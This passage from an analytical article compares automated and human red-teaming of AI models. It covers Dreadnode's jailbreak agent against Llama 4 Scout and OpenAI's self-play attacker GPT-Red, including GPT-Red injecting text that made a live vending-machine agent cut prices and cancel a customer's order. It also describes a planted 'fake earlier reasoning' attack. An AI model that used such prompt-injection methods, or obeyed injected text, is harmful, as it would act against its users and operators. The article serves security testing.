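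In one demonstration, an agent attacked Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 68 harmful goals. It made 7,727 trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. One person working at the pace of Ganguli's crowdworkers, ten conversations an hour, would have needed 773 hours, or about 19 working weeks, to hold that many conversations.

However, the "weeks" in the paper are the time that Dheekonda and colleagues say operators currently spend assembling attacks from software libraries such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which already automate the conversations. They timed their own agent but had no expert perform the same test with PyRIT, and they acknowledge that evaluating the agent's choices against an expert's would require a controlled experiment. They nevertheless say that the three-hour run "directly validates" their claim. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which offers the agent on its commercial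 platform and would benefit if customers believed the claim.

The three hours also covered only a limited test. A full assessment would take days, an estimate based on Dreadnode's own unpublished experience. Llama 4 Scout was an easy target too, since 80 percent of attacks succeeded without any transformation of the prompt. The same agent might need far longer to break the heavily protected systems that took the UK AI Security Institute's experts six or seven hours.

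The reported success rate of about 85 percent seems to count many refusals as successes. Of 674 attacks, 401 (59.5 percent) led to a full jailbreak, 20 led to partial compliance and 253 ended in a refusal. The 85 percent appears to come from dividing the 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 of those findings must have been refusals, because only 421 attacks led to a full jailbreak or partial compliance. The paper lists exactly 152 findings of low severity.

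Once attacks are automated, most of the remaining time goes into deciding which results to believe. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, though Dreadnode's platform lets people correct its verdicts. At the STAR study's rate of 12 minutes each, checking all 573 findings would take about 115 hours. A reviewer could check only a sample or the worst cases, but the 232 findings rated critical would still take about 46 hours.

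### GPT-Red against the crowd

The strongest evidence for automation comes from GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI described in July 2026. The company trained it specifically to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other.

In each round, the training software selects a task (such as searching the web or editing code), a harmful goal, and a place where an outsider could plant text. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, then submits one attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out, such as changes to the user's instructions. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. Both models learn from the result, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as the defenders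 improve.

To compare it with people, OpenAI used a copy of the Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* According to the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training. The size of the gap makes it hard to dismiss, but the two sides worked under very different conditions:

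| | People in the original contest | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any of 13 models, with names hidden | GPT-5.1 |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes | Rewards during training |
| Preparation | Anything from none to years of practice | One of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs |
| View of the task | The whole conversation before the planted text | In training, usually the latest user message and the original text |
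| Feedback | The agent's reply, and a verdict on request | In training, the agent's actions, graders' feedback and often the probability of each token |

People had some advantages, including a fuller view of the conversation, but they had little reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1 because they could switch to another model or scenario whenever they got stuck. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* confirms that they spread their effort unevenly.

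By a rough calculation, that effort may have been small. The contest's 271,588 chats come to about 20,900 per model. Most models attracted 130 to 160 people, so a typical person held about 140 chats with a given model, or about four for each of the 37 scenarios. If GPT-5.1 received an average share, most people had little chance to learn from their first few refusals before moving on. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many tries GPT-Red had.

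The prize money came to about 15 cents per chat. Better-paid experts who had to spend a full day on each scenario would probably have scored above 13 percent, though nobody knows by how much. The contest also had a strict rule that an attack had to cause the harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply. For a fair comparison, OpenAI's copy of the contest would have to apply the same rule to GPT-Red.

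Another result from Wallace and colleagues helps explain the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human participants when it could submit only one attack per scenario. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did far better still. Much of GPT-Red's advantage over people came from practice and the chance to revise, which an experienced tester with enough time would also have.

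OpenAI also used GPT-Red against Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then used the resulting attacks on the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. People had described the system, built the simulation and chosen the three goals beforehand.

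Few companies could build their own GPT-Red. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that researchers worked on it for more than a year and that OpenAI won't release it. Wallace and colleagues call its training the largest documented run for language-model safety, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the cost. Automated testing of strong defences can be expensive even without such training. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the 700,000 hours OpenAI used in its jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 would cost $1.4 million, enough to pay for 14,000 hours of a specialist's work at $100 an hour.

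A large developer can spread this cost over many products and use the attacks for training as well as testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a user's own message. But MIT Technology Review reports that just under 23 percent of a selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks still worked on GPT-5.6, down from more than 90 percent on GPT-5.

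Training a model on GPT-Red's attacks also makes GPT-Red less useful for testing that model. A model trained on thousands of attacks from one source should resist that source well, but it may still be vulnerable to a different kind of attacker. Wallace and colleagues point out that models trained on earlier attack data learned to resist the attacks in that data but remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted. GPT-Red produces more varied attacks, which should help, but the developer still needs to test the model with an independent attacker.

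### What people still have to do

Automated attackers can now take over most of the repetitive work in a well-defined test. The remaining work requires knowledge of the product, its users or the subject, and people have to do most of it before the automated attacks can start.

People choose which harms to test and how much risk is acceptable. Even Dheekonda and colleagues, who argue for automation, leave these decisions to the operator. An agent can suggest that a hotel test for leaked addresses, but the hotel has to decide whether a leaked surname is serious enough to delay a launch.

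People also set up the scenarios. Gray Swan designed its 41 scenarios with government institutes and AI companies. For the coding scenarios, the designers copied real software projects and based the conversations on real transcripts. OpenAI reduced this work by converting tasks it already used to train its models. A hospital or hotel is unlikely to have thousands of such tasks, and would have to build its own scenarios.

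Automated attackers can now invent new types of attack, which only people used to do. An early version of GPT-Red found a way to plant text that a model mistakes for its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen this attack before, and it worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. However, outside researchers came up with a very similar attack at around the same time, apparently independently, during a public hackathon. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes another new class of attack, which automated testing found in the company's browser agent, prompting a security update.

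MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers find easy, and not yet very good with images. Other automated attackers do hold conversations. Crescendo, one of the methods in Dreadnode's demonstration, escalates gradually over several messages. OpenAI says that people still find attacks that GPT-Red misses. Its staff can then give GPT-Red these attacks and have it search for variations.

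It is probably most efficient for people to find attacks and for automated attackers to vary them. Once a person finds an injection that works in a guest review, an automated attacker can reword it, translate it and try it in other places, which would otherwise take the person a week. This division of labour resembles the mixed approach that OpenAI described in 2024.

Developers also continue to pay for human attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection ran again in both July and August 2026, with OpenAI among its partners. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such competitions a unique way to assess how well AI systems resist attackers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that human expertise will remain very important, and that it would be useful to know where human testing is needed most.

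Automated attackers can probably take over more of the work when a program can easily recognise a failure. For many prompt injections, a program can check whether the agent sent an email, deleted a file or changed a price, which is one reason the automated attack loop works so well for them. Even so, 34 of Gray Swan's 41 scenarios also needed a language model to judge the agent's final reply, usually to decide whether the agent had concealed the attack. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

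Automation helps much less when only a specialist can recognise the failure. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. An attacking model can ask about 10,000 pairs overnight, but somebody has to supply a reliable list of dangerous interactions or read the answers. Pharmacists would still have to handle cases the list doesn't cover, such as a combination that is dangerous only for someone who is dehydrated. If the grader doesn't account for dehydration, the attacker will never receive a high score for finding that failure and may learn to search for others instead.

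Automation therefore saves the most time when a company tests the same application many times. In the earlier example, 20 applications each change 12 times a year, and a 40-hour manual retest after every change takes 9,600 hours a year in total. Suppose the company instead spends 40 hours building an automated test for each application, and four hours after each change updating the test and checking its results. It also gives people 40 hours a year to attack each application however they like.

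| Work in the first year | Hours |
|---|---|
| Building 20 automated tests | 800 |
| Updating and checking them after 240 changes | 960 |
| Open-ended manual testing of 20 applications | 800 |
| Total | 2,560 |

Under these assumptions, the work falls from 5.3 person-years to 1.4, not counting computing costs. In later years, without the building work, it would fall to about one person-year. Another change to an existing application would add only four hours. A new application would add 128 hours in its first year, because it needs its own goals, realistic data and rules for success, and people to look for failures that its automated test doesn't cover.
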